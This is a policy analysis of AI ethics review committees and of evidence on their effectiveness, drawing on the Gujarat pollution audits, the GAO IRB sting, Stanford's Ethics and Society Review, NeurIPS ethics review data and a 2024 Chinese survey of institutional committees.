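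Firms that can buy outside review can also shop for a lenient reviewer. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes that private regulators sell their services to AI companies under government oversight, concedes that these regulators might help their clients cheat on the government's goals. The best test of this worry comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to commission a yearly audit from a private firm. Under the system's safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

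Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two regions. Half the plants kept the existing system, in which they chose and paid their own auditors, often for less than the measurements would have cost. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, and had a technical agency repeat about a fifth of the readings unannounced. In the second year they also tied these auditors' pay to accuracy. Late that year, the agency also repeated readings at a random sample of plants under the old system, and found that 29 per cent of audits there had falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to do so, and the plants reduced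 their pollution. Auditors who worked for both groups of plants at once reported more truthfully at the plants that neither chose nor paid them.

Duflo and colleagues made all these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. An agency can also measure a plant's emissions a second time, but it can't measure whether a chatbot's benefits justify its risks. Still, the result supports the view that reviewers favour whoever hires them, and it suggests that the same people will behave differently under different incentives. Chinese firms that commission a service centre hire their reviewer much as the plants did, although the authorities supervise the centres.

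The remaining premise, that a refusal costs the firm money, often holds. But a harmful product can bring lawsuits and drive away customers, so a committee that stops one may save the firm more than it loses in sales. The conflict arises where the firm would keep the profit and other people would bear most of the harm. *Both eyes open* adds that if the prize for being first to market is large enough, a firm's rewards for lenient reviewers could outweigh any incentive a government offers.

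### What a legal duty could add

An engineer who objects to a launch is usually alone in objecting, and the firm has a deadline to meet. If the law requires a review, the engineer can say that launching without one would be illegal, and the firm's lawyers have a reason to agree. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, studied ethics workers in technology companies and similarly concluded that regulation gives firms an incentive to prioritize ethics work.

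Regulation can also produce empty procedures. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) cites research by the legal scholar Ari Waldman on privacy professionals, who often complied superficially with the rules without meaningfully protecting consumers. Requiring a review helps the engineer only if someone would notice that the review was a sham.

Written records are a second reason to expect more from a mandated committee. If members warn of a danger in the minutes and the firm goes ahead, a court may later treat the minutes as evidence that the firm knew. Management therefore has a reason to listen even to a committee it could overrule. But this legal risk can also lead members to write less down, or lead the firm to route its reviews through lawyers and claim confidentiality.

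A required review may also lead staff to drop or fix weak proposals before submitting them, but only while the committee seems willing to reject some. A team that has seen twenty approvals in a row has little reason to expect a rejection.

Finally, a firm loses less by refusing a project if its competitors are under the same duty. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) offers some support for this. It uses a mathematical game to model a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it. Suitable safety standards for both players worked as a commitment and improved both safety and performance, while a weak standard for the specialist alone could make the technology less safe than no standard. The players are supply-chain partners, so the result applies to rivals only by analogy. A duty to hold a review is also looser than a safety standard,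 so the firm with the stricter committee may still lose the market.

### A worked example

Suppose a project would earn a firm $100 million but might cause harm that would cost other people $1,000 million. If the profit is the only benefit, the project is worth doing as long as the chance of harm is below 10 per cent, the point at which the expected harm equals the profit. But if the firm expected the harm to cost it only $200 million, in compensation and lost sales, it would go ahead at any risk below 50 per cent.

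A reviewer may also consider her own position. If she refuses a project, she loses an amount *r*, perhaps through a missed bonus or a slower promotion. If she approves a project that then causes harm, she loses *f*. When the chance of harm is *q*, approving loses her *q* × *f* on average, so she refuses when *q* × *f* is greater than *r*, which means when *q* is greater than *r* / *f*.

If refusing a project costs a committee member three months' salary and approving a harmful one costs her ten, she will approve any project with a risk of harm below 30 per cent (3 / 10). At a 20 per cent risk, approval costs her two months' salary on average, so she approves the project even though the expected harm to other people, $200 million, is twice the profit.

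Even so, she constrains the firm if her refusal holds, because she rejects a 40 per cent risk that management would have accepted. To remove this constraint, the firm only has to raise the cost of refusing to five months' salary, which moves her limit to 50 per cent, the same as its own. A firm that controls its reviewers' careers can do this without discussing a particular project with them.

Reforms change one or both of her costs, given here in months of salary:

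| Arrangement | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving a harmful project | She refuses above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm appoints her | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| An outside body appoints her | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| She is liable for harm | 3 | 30 | 10% |
| The firm must publish her decisions | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| The firm must publish them and punishes public refusals harder | 6 | 20 | 30% |
| An outside body appoints her and she is liable | 1 | 30 | about 3% |

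If outsiders would otherwise trace only half of the failures to a committee member, publication doubles her expected penalty for a harmful approval. It can also make a refusal more embarrassing for the firm, and if the firm punishes her for that, the benefit disappears.

Reforms can also make a reviewer too cautious. A reviewer who is both appointed from outside the firm and liable for harm would block a project with a 5 per cent risk of harm, even though the profit is twice the expected harm. One who lost nothing by refusing would refuse any project with the slightest risk. Independence removes the pressure to approve projects, but the reviewer still needs to be given a reason to approve good ones.

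All of this assumes that she knows the risk. If the firm's file makes a 20 per cent risk look like 8 per cent, she will approve the project even if her limit is right. Outside appointment and liability do little to prevent this unless they also lead her to look beyond the file.

### Adding a second panel

China's expert panels see only the projects that a firm's committee has approved. If 50 of 100 projects deserve approval, a committee that approves 80 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the bad ones passes 40 good projects and 20 bad ones. A panel with the same skill, judging these 60 independently, then passes 32 good projects and 8 bad ones. The second review reduces wrongful approvals from 20 to 8 but increases wrongful refusals from 10 to 18, because the panel adds refusals of its own and cannot revive projects that the committee refused.

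*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two reviewers who must both accept a project with two who can each accept it alone. If all the reviewers are equally careful, the first pair accepts fewer bad projects and also fewer good ones.

However, reviewers may become less careful when there is a second check. Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers who must both approve a project set a lower bar, since each knows that the other is also checking. These reviewers have no careers to protect and only want to choose profitable projects, so even honest people can become less strict in this way. In the example, if the committee and panel relied on each other so much that each let through 65 per cent of the bad projects, 21 would pass, one more than with the careful committee alone.

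The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards can make a site less secure, because the guards may fail in the same way, leave the work to one another, or lead everyone to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three effects. A panel that works from the same file as the committee could fail in the same way the committee does. If it shares all the committee's mistakes, all 20 bad projects get through.

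A panel can also make the committee stricter, but only if being overturned hurts a reviewer more than refusing would have. The reviewer who loses three months' salary by refusing a project, and ten by approving a harmful one, approves when the chance of harm is below 30 per cent. If a panel stops 60 per cent of such projects and being overturned costs her nothing, that limit rises to 75 per cent, because she can leave the refusal to the panel. If being overturned costs her four months' salary, the limit falls to 15 per cent. A Chinese committee can also avoid the panel altogether, since it decides whether a project is on the re-review list.

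### Proposals for stronger boards

Most proposals for AI ethics boards try to reduce the firm's control over money, membership or information. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company should fund its board indirectly, so that it can't use the budget as leverage. Their example is Meta's Oversight Board, which has an annual budget of $20 million that Meta funds several years in advance through a trust. An article in Just Security describes Meta's position as the trust's only contributor as a vulnerability, but finds the board's independence intact so far. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for organisations that evaluate AI, want evaluators to be paid by someone other than the firms they evaluate. The reform in Gujarat included the same change, so this proposal has better evidence behind it than most.

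An article in Tech Policy Press also proposes letting the board control its own membership and apply standards that the company can't change for convenience, such as international human rights law. Fixed standards would make it easier for outsiders to see when a board had been lenient, but they would need to be more precise than the Chinese review criteria, under which reviewers mostly judge whether a firm's conduct is reasonable.

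Schuett and colleagues suggest that the board cross-check several sources, including internal auditors and a few trusted employees, so that it depends less on management for information. Some members could attend project meetings, and whistleblowers could bring their concerns to the board. But building these relationships takes time, and many boards meet only a few times a year. Internal auditors may also be unavailable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of twelve developers a score of zero on whether they involve internal audit in their safety decisions.

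The most demanding proposal on decision-making power, published in Fortune (2022), would give the AI committee a veto and require its head to sign off on every AI project, as a bank's chief risk officer does. Schuett and colleagues consider a softer rule, under which the company's directors could override the ethics board only by the same majority that the board had reached. They also warn that requiring a high quorum or majority can bias a board towards inaction. A deadlocked board would stop a project that needs its approval, but would let the project proceed if the board had to object to stop it.

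Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to create a board with legally binding powers, because it would weaken the company's control. It would therefore be hard to persuade companies to adopt the best designs, which is an argument for a mandate. Schuett and colleagues also describe boards as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates other safeguards, and warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board.

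Recent US state laws have focused on outside evaluators rather than internal committees. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a law in September 2026 letting the state designate independent verification organisations, though developers do not have to use one. Illinois requires large developers to undergo independent annual audits of catastrophic risk from 2028.

Giving the state a larger role also creates a risk of capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the largest AI companies could gain great influence over a central government regulator, even without corruption. AIAL's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* draws the opposite conclusion from similar concerns and calls for binding rules on conflicts of interest between government and industry. This disagreement matters less for committees than for regulators, because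 a committee appointed by its own firm starts out less independent than a government body.

### Ethics washing

Harsher critics say that firms never meant their committees to constrain them. They call this ethics washing, which *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines as using the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require real concessions. The paper cites an ethnographer who often heard people at Silicon Valley events describe ethics as the self-regulation needed to hold off the government. It also recounts how Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, saw the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed body, turn political questions about criminal justice into technical ones. He wrote that its recommendations "aligned consistently with the corporate agenda".

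*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics washing as treating ethics as a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. A firm that does this publishes its values, but product plans and release schedules determine what it does. Organisation theorists call this gap between public commitments and practice "decoupling", a concept that *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) applies to technology firms.

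*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) includes a moral argument that company ethics work usually does little good, even if no one has bad motives, because the company limits what its ethicists and boards may examine and informally discourages them from going further. Sincere members can't fix this, and their presence may make the firm look better than it is.

Replies have come mainly from philosophers. Bietti, in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts much of the criticism but objects to dismissing ethics itself because companies misuse the word. She argues that moral philosophy does not prescribe self-regulation or any other form of governance, and that people can use it to question a company's whole business. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, adds that we can use criticism of AI to hide our own responsibility for the values and behaviour these systems embody.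 Both replies defend ethical thinking, but neither gives a reason to trust a committee that a firm controls.

A legal mandate weakens the charge that a firm set up its committee to avoid regulation, since regulation required the committee. But a mandated committee may still exist only for show. Daily Nous' *When There’s no Fun in Funding* describes researchers who chair ethics advisory boards on large projects and come to sense that the boards exist mainly to satisfy compliance requirements. A firm's motive also doesn't reliably predict what its committee does. A company that creates one for publicity may later find it embarrassing to ignore, and a sincere company may give its committee no power.

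The timing of a committee's advice is easier to check than the firm's motive. In *The Systemic Symbolic Management of Corporate Purpose and Social Responsibility*, James Westphal, who studies corporate boards, reports on surveys and interviews about sustainability committees. Directors did not normally expect the full board to consider these committees' concerns when it made strategic decisions. If social or environmental effects came up at all, it was usually after the decision, when the company was preparing to explain it to outsiders. Managers still cited the committees as evidence of their commitment. The equivalent check for an AI ethics committee is to compare the date of its opinion with the date the firm committed itself to the training run or launch.

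## Tests of research ethics boards: undercover applications, comparisons and trials of new review

Research ethics boards are the oldest mandated committees and the only ones that outsiders have tested directly by sending them applications and comparing the answers. Most of this evidence comes from medical studies and US institutional review boards (IRBs). More recently, Stanford University and several AI conferences have tried reviewing research for harm to society, which is closer to what an AI firm's committee has to judge.

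### The undercover test of 2009

In January 2008, investigators at GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, began testing whether a dishonest company could get ethics approval. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes the operation. The investigators invented a medical device company with only a mailbox for an address, a researcher with a false CV and a counterfeit medical licence, and a device that was supposed to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the government's examples of "significant risk" products. The investigators left parts of the study plan vague and sent it to three commercial boards, chosen because their initial paperwork looked lighter than other boards'.

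One board unanimously approved the study after asking for minor edits, such as a consent form that people with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. Members recorded in the minutes that the device was "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the device for sale. The board did not search the FDA's public database, which would have shown no such clearance, or ask for the results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned.

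The other two boards asked so many questions that the investigators, who had no medical expertise, gave up. One board asked for the animal results, and the other asked for the diagram on which the researcher would record his incisions. An employee of one board later called the plan "junk", and a member of the other said it was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the CV or the licence.

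All three boards were commercial, so a bias towards paying clients cannot by itself explain why only one approved the application. The stricter boards asked for the evidence behind its claims, which stopped the applicant because it had none. An AI firm's committee could likewise ask for raw test results instead of the project team's summary.

With only three boards in the sample, one approval would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 1 and 90 per cent, even if GAO had picked the boards at random. GAO sent nothing to university boards, so the test can't show whether commercial boards are worse. The test also measured resistance to fraud, whereas a firm's committee more often has to question colleagues who sincerely believe in their project.

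The investigators also set up a fictitious IRB and advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. To test federal oversight, the investigators registered the board with the Department of Health and Human Services. The department then accepted the fictitious company's assurance, a declaration an institution must make before it can receive federal money for research on people, even though the company had named the fictitious board as its reviewer.

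Three employees at the department handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurances a month. Officials told GAO that they did not check whether the information was true and that further checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff. They expected the later funding process to catch anyone who lied. But one of the boards that turned down the study told GAO that the assurance number on the company's website had made the company look credible.

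ProPublica identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB of Colorado, which admitted that it had been "mistaken despite the best of intentions" and promised reforms. In April 2009 it announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. Coast's leniency led to its closure only because GAO had obtained its minutes and described them publicly. An AI firm's committee that keeps its files closed is much less likely to face such consequences.

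### Inspection and ownership

Federal inspectors still visit few boards. In a 2023 report, GAO counted about 2,300 IRBs in the United States and found that one of the two agencies overseeing them aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, the agency would need more than 500 years to visit every board once, although the other agency also inspects boards.

Most IRBs are at universities, and GAO found that these reviewed most of the research on certain investigational drugs between 2012 and 2020. Commercial boards had been merging. GAO traced the mergers that formed Advarra and, according to JD Supra, examined consolidation by two large for-profit IRBs. Senator Elizabeth Warren was one of the lawmakers who had requested GAO's report. Her office argued that private equity firms had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight by buying up boards (Office of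 Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023).

Investors who want a quick return have a reason to prefer fast approvals, so it is plausible that boards owned by private equity protect people less well. But nobody could show this, because the federal agencies that oversee the boards had never measured how well any of them protect people. One of GAO's four recommendations was that the agencies look for ways to measure it.

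### A forged approval in Shenzhen

The best-known failure of hospital ethics approval in China involved a false document that nobody checked in time. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Other scientists condemned the experiment, partly because doctors already had safer ways to stop a father from passing on the virus.

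He Jiankui had an ethics approval form, dated March 2017, from a private women's and children's hospital in Shenzhen. The hospital denied that its ethics committee had met to discuss the project and said it suspected that someone had forged the signatures. The city's health authority said the hospital had broken the rules by not registering its committee.

In January 2019, investigators for Guangdong province reported that He Jiankui had used a forged ethics review document to recruit eight couples and had deliberately avoided supervision. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, fined him 3 million yuan and convicted two of his colleagues. The court confirmed that the experiment had led to the birth of three babies.

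According to the official account, no committee reviewed the experiment, so none misjudged it. A call to the hospital could have shown that the form was false, but about twenty months passed between the form's date and the first press report. The US officials who registered GAO's fictitious board made a similar mistake when they checked that the paperwork was complete but not that it was true. The proof of ethics review that Chinese AI firms submit with an algorithm filing is also worth little unless the regulator confirms it with the committee.

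The case led to changes in Chinese law. A provision in the Civil Code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect ethics and the public interest. A criminal law amendment that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime to implant gene-edited or cloned human embryos, punishable by up to seven years in prison. In July 2019 the leadership had approved plans for a national science and technology ethics committee. The 2022 Opinions and the 2023 Measures extended ethics review to other fields, including AI, and put basic research that edits the genes of human embryos on the list for expert re-review.

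These reforms make it harder to fake an approval and riskier to do research without one. They do less to stop a real committee from approving whatever its employer wants, which is the more likely problem in an AI firm.

### One study, many boards

Researchers have also tested boards by sending the same honest application to several of them. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes a low-risk study of how to improve hospital care, which needed approval at 14 sites. Twelve boards used a fast procedure and two discussed the study at a full meeting. Eleven sites required written consent from participants and three did not. The boards took 14 days on average to approve the study, but the local researchers had taken 45 days to submit it, a delay the team thought might be due to unclear definitions and different readings of the rules.

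The boards disagreed about how to review the study and what to ask of participants, but not about whether it should go ahead. Because the study was low-risk, it can't show how they would have treated a dangerous one. Some of the variation may be reasonable, because hospitals serve different patients.

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covers studies of research ethics committees, of which 104, or 53 per cent, examined how committees are set up and run. Sixty-one looked at variation between committees, 50 at the outcomes of review, and 26 at whether reviews met existing standards. Several of these 26 found that institutional review boards interpreted and applied the same guidelines differently, and some noted that boards gave much more attention to informed consent than to other criteria.

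Boards may focus on consent forms partly because every member can read one. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* describes a study of 28 members without scientific training who sat on the 14 boards of the National Institutes of Health. They said they contributed actively and other members listened to them, but a large majority saw consent documents as their main responsibility. At academic health centres, by contrast, lay members and members from outside the institution felt ill prepared and not respected. Chinese AI committees must also include people from other organisations, but their presence alone does not show that they influence decisions.

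It is less clear whether boards also make the research safer. A 2011 systematic review by Abbott and Grady of 43 studies of US academic boards documented delays and inconsistent decisions but found no published study that had evaluated whether the boards were effective.

*Institutional Review Board Assessment* explains why it is so hard to measure the harm that a board prevents. Researchers would need a comparison group that took part in unreviewed studies, which would be very difficult or impossible to arrange. Comparing one board with another would miss the effect of the system as a whole, because scientists who expect a review design their studies to pass it. The article adds that obviously unethical proposals are now rare, so boards mostly refine acceptable studies.

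### Stanford's review of harm to society

US federal rules tell IRBs not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", so an IRB reviewing a face recognition system would largely leave out the risk that a government might later use it against dissidents. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) notes that concern about such downstream harms is growing but that no well-established processes exist for dealing with them.

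Stanford University began the best-documented trial of a new form of review in 2020. Its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) examines proposals for grants from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, *ESR*, 2021). Applicants attach a statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to other countries, and explain how the project's design reduces them. The institute first selects the proposals it would like to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel discusses the most worrying proposals. The institute releases no money until the review is complete, but it makes the final decision.

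In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and asked for further responses on three of the small ones. It eventually supported all 41. It could recommend against funding a project but treated this as a last resort.

Some of the changes the panel obtained were more substantial than others. One team wanted to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers and whether the software would neglect pupils who were likely to drop out. The team made commitments about the research itself, promising to design the system for use with a teacher in the room and to test it with diverse groups. Another team was developing sensors that detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to watch staff. When the panel asked for specific safeguards, the researchers wrote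 about protecting their data but not about what would happen once a company sold the technology. The panel settled for a promise to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey afterwards. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58 per cent felt that it had influenced the design of their project. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent for that share. Among researchers whom the panel had asked to respond, 67 per cent felt that the review had influenced their design.

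Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't know what the researchers had thought about ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied because they liked the idea of the review. There was no comparison group, and researchers may credit the review with changes they would have made anyway. Even so, these results are better evidence of changed conditions than the IRB studies, because the panel saw the projects before the work began and the published cases show what each team promised.

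The programme has since grown. Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. Bias came up as a risk in 80 per cent of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. One team, which planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, realised that its algorithm could also help someone design poisons. It promised to monitor how people used the tool, but the panel pressed it to do more. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for help. In response, the panel developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

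According to the submission, the panel tells the funder when a project's risks outweigh its benefits, but the submission does not include a count of these cases. The review was still running in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000, requires a one-page ESR statement, and lists the panel's recommendation as one of seven selection criteria. The first-year figures therefore remain the best public record of how often the panel demands changes, and they include no refusals.

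### Ethics review at AI conferences

Conferences review papers after most of the research is done, but they control publication, which AI researchers badly want. At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, technical reviewers can flag a paper for specialist ethics reviewers to examine. According to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), the conference could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone in 2020 but could in 2021.

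The NeurIPS 2021 ethics review hardly used its power to reject papers. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers. The organisers accepted eight on condition that the authors made changes, and eventually published all eight. They rejected one paper from the main programme because the authors could not have fixed its problems in time. The organisers described the process as "educational, not prohibitive".

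| Review | Reviewed or flagged | Conditions | Refusals on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford ESR, first year | 41 proposals reviewed | 16 had to respond | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main programme | 265 of 9,122 papers flagged | 8 accepted on condition | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 of 13,321 papers flagged | No figure published | No figure published |
| ICLR 2026 | 1,100 papers flagged | No figure published | No figure published |

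NeurIPS accepted 16 per cent of the papers flagged for ethics review in 2021, compared with 25.6 per cent of all papers, and authors withdrew flagged papers more often. This does not show that ethics reviewers kept them out, because some technical reviewers had flagged papers they simply disliked, for example for poorly presented results, and those papers were less likely to be accepted anyway.

The same conference carried out the most direct test of whether ethics flags are consistent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers secretly sent about 10 per cent of the papers to two separate committees. Of the 882 papers that remained under review, one committee flagged 23 on ethical grounds and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would have produced an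 overlap of less than one paper on average, so the flags carried some information. They were still much less consistent than ordinary judgements of quality. A paper accepted by one committee had about a 50 per cent chance of acceptance by the other, while a flagged paper had about a 13 per cent chance of a second flag.

Ethics specialists disagreed too. Bengio and colleagues' figures imply that one reviewer found an ethical issue and the other found none in about a quarter of the papers with two ethics reviews. The organisers blamed much of the inconsistency on uncertainty about what to flag, so better instructions might help. They also ran a keyword search late in the process and found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices.

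Similar problems persisted in 2022. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 papers that reviewers had flagged in the main programme. The separate programme for datasets received fewer papers, but a larger share of them raised ethical concerns. Of its 81 flagged papers, 31 had confirmed issues. The ethics chairs considered four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, but left the final decisions to that programme's chairs. People were still asking whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper.

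NeurIPS (2023) published the number of flags for that year but not what happened to the papers. The share of papers flagged fell from 4.37 to 3.77 per cent, which the organisers interpreted as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Reviewers may instead have just used the flag differently, given how little two committees agreed in 2021. In 2023 they also had to name a specific concern, which could have deterred some who had previously flagged papers without giving a reason.

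At ICLR, another large AI conference, Nishi and colleagues counted 107 flagged papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. They found that few authors there changed their methods after a rejection or withdrawal. In the 25 review histories they read, usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, while the rest discussed technical matters, so authors could often win over the other reviewers without addressing the concern.

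Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three agreed. One called peer review an "editorial process", and another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results almost unchanged. Three volunteers are too few to represent a whole field, but their accounts are consistent with the comparison of papers.

The eight conditional acceptances at NeurIPS in 2021 ended differently. Those authors were about to publish at a leading conference and would have lost their place if they had refused the conditions. The groups are not strictly comparable, since the eight had technically strong papers and may have been more willing to cooperate. Still, the difference suggests that reviewers get more from authors by accepting a paper conditionally than by rejecting it and leaving them free to submit elsewhere. Nishi and colleagues propose making authors tell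 the next conference, in confidence, about earlier ethics flags. A similar rule inside a firm would require a team that resubmits a project under a new name to disclose a committee's earlier objections.

The organisers of NAACL, a conference on language technology, report in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* that they accepted six papers after setting conditions and rejected one. They thought ethics review highly valuable but found it very hard to do well once papers had been submitted, and wanted as much of it as possible to happen earlier.

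NeurIPS continued its ethics reviews in 2026. The conference does not publicly label flagged papers, and researchers whose papers are accepted can choose whether to publish their ethics reviews (Hyland and Moss, 2026, *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers*). This protects researchers from public attacks over a mistaken flag, but it also means outsiders mostly see the reviews that researchers are happy to show.

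### What carries over to AI firms

The clearest lesson for AI firms is that reviewers need to see the evidence behind an application. Reviewers who trusted the file in GAO's false application approved it, while those who asked for the underlying results rejected it. A firm's committee also relies on a file that the applicant wrote, but it can check the test results more easily than an outside board can, because they are on the firm's own servers. It needs only the right to see them and enough time to read them.

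Reviewers on AI ethics committees probably disagree with one another too, perhaps more than IRBs do. IRBs still read their rules differently after decades of interpretation by courts, agencies and universities, and AI committees apply newer and vaguer criteria. A firm with one committee will never notice the disagreement, because nobody else reviews the same project. Firms or regulators could copy the NeurIPS experiment at little cost by sending a sample of projects to two sets of reviewers. In China, the service centres that review projects for firms could provide the second set.

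Consent requirements from medical research are hard to apply to AI. A medical board can identify the people at risk and require researchers to warn them and let them leave. Someone whose voice a stranger clones has not joined a study and can't withdraw from it. Consent, which IRBs examine most closely, is therefore the part of their review that helps an AI committee least. US rules also exclude from IRB review the long-range effects that worry people most about AI. Stanford's panel and the conferences show that reviewers can raise such effects and sometimes get researchers to respond, but no one has followed the projects long enough to find out whether this made society safer.

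Stanford's panel also has a power that a company's committee may lack, because it can withhold money that researchers need and cannot easily get elsewhere in the university. A technology firm spends its own money, and the managers who want a project often control the budget. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie ethics review to other resources, such as permission to hire staff or interns. Computing time would be an obvious choice for AI developers, since no team can train a large model without it. If the firm's computing department could not start a large training run without the committee's approval, the committee would have leverage similar to the Stanford panel's, as long as management could not waive the rule.

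None of these tests shows what reviewers do when their own institution has as much to lose from a refusal as a technology firm might. If Stanford withholds a $75,000 grant, it can give the money to another project, and a conference that rejects a paper has thousands of others. A firm that cancels a large model may lose its investment and its lead over competitors.

Finally, IRBs and Stanford's panel start from a plan for a project with a beginning and an end. Researchers need approval to change an IRB protocol, and Stanford planned to check projects once a year through their grant reports. AI developers may retrain a model, connect it to new tools and change its safeguards many times in a year, so a committee that approved the original plan may soon be responsible for a different system. Medicine has begun to adapt. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* describes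 a proposal to divide the ethical review of medical AI into stages. Researchers first explore the data, then evaluate the system silently, and only then study it prospectively in the clinic. An AI firm could set similar stages before training, internal use and release, but its committee would still have to decide which changes in between are large enough to need another review.

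## Surveys and registers: how many firms have a committee, and of what kind

In 2024, most Chinese firms in a national survey had no ethics review committee. *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (Xia, Wang and Ge, 2026) reports on how 313 institutions manage the ethics of their research. Of the 89 firms among them, 17 had a committee. Thirteen of those 17 had fewer than the seven members that the 2023 Measures require, so only four firms had a committee that met the minimum.

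### The survey of 313 institutions

A state body, the China National Center for Biotechnology Development, ran the survey online between May and July 2024, starting five months after the 2023 Measures took effect. It sent the questionnaire to institutions that had held national research projects in biomedicine and population health since 2016. At each institution, someone in charge of the ethics committee or ethics office filled in one copy. The researchers received 386 copies, then removed duplicates and institutions that did not work in sensitive fields such as AI, medicine or the life sciences.

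| | Medical institutions | Universities | Research institutes | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the survey | 53 | 99 | 72 | 89 |
| Have ethics rules | 53 (100%) | 94 (95%) | 62 (86%) | 47 (53%) |
| Have a committee | 53 (100%) | 86 (87%) | 56 (78%) | 17 (19%) |
| Have a committee of at least seven | 53 (100%) | 76 (77%) | 47 (65%) | 4 (4%) |
| Monitor ethical risks | 53 (100%) | 93 (94%) | 64 (89%) | 67 (75%) |

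Hospitals probably lead because they have had the duty longest. They already had to register their committees at the time of the He Jiankui case, five years before the 2023 Measures. Hospitals also do research on patients, which nearly always needs ethical approval, while some of the firms may never test anything on people. The survey can't separate these two explanations.

Having too few members breaches the Chinese rules and can also prevent a committee from meeting. At least five members must attend, so a committee of four can never hold a valid meeting, and a committee of five cannot hold one if anyone is absent. Xia and colleagues also found too few members with a background in ethics, law or sociology at universities, institutes and firms. Many members came from biomedicine, partly because of which institutions the study covered.

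The firms' written rules were narrow too. Most were operating procedures for research on human subjects or laboratory animals, not for decisions such as whether to release a language model. They generally did not provide for a committee, review throughout a project, risk assessment or emergencies.

Some of the answers seem overstated. Eighty-four of the 89 firms reported that they actively assess the risks of their research, and 67 reported a system for monitoring ethical risks, but only 47 had any ethics rules. At least 20 firms therefore reported monitoring ethical risks without having ethics rules. They may have counted ordinary safety procedures, since the survey treated adverse-event reporting as a form of monitoring. The number of committees is probably more reliable, because a respondent knows whether a committee exists and how many people sit on it.

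The true share of biomedical firms with a committee may have been lower than 19 per cent. Firms with neither a committee nor an ethics office had nobody obvious to answer the questionnaire, and those that did answer were reporting their own compliance to a state body, so they may have overstated it. The sample is also small. Even if the 89 firms had been selected at random, which they were not, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 28 per cent.

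A firm without a committee may still have complied with the law, either because it did no sensitive research or because it relied on the committee of a hospital that ran its trials. The AI rules also let a firm without a committee use a service centre.

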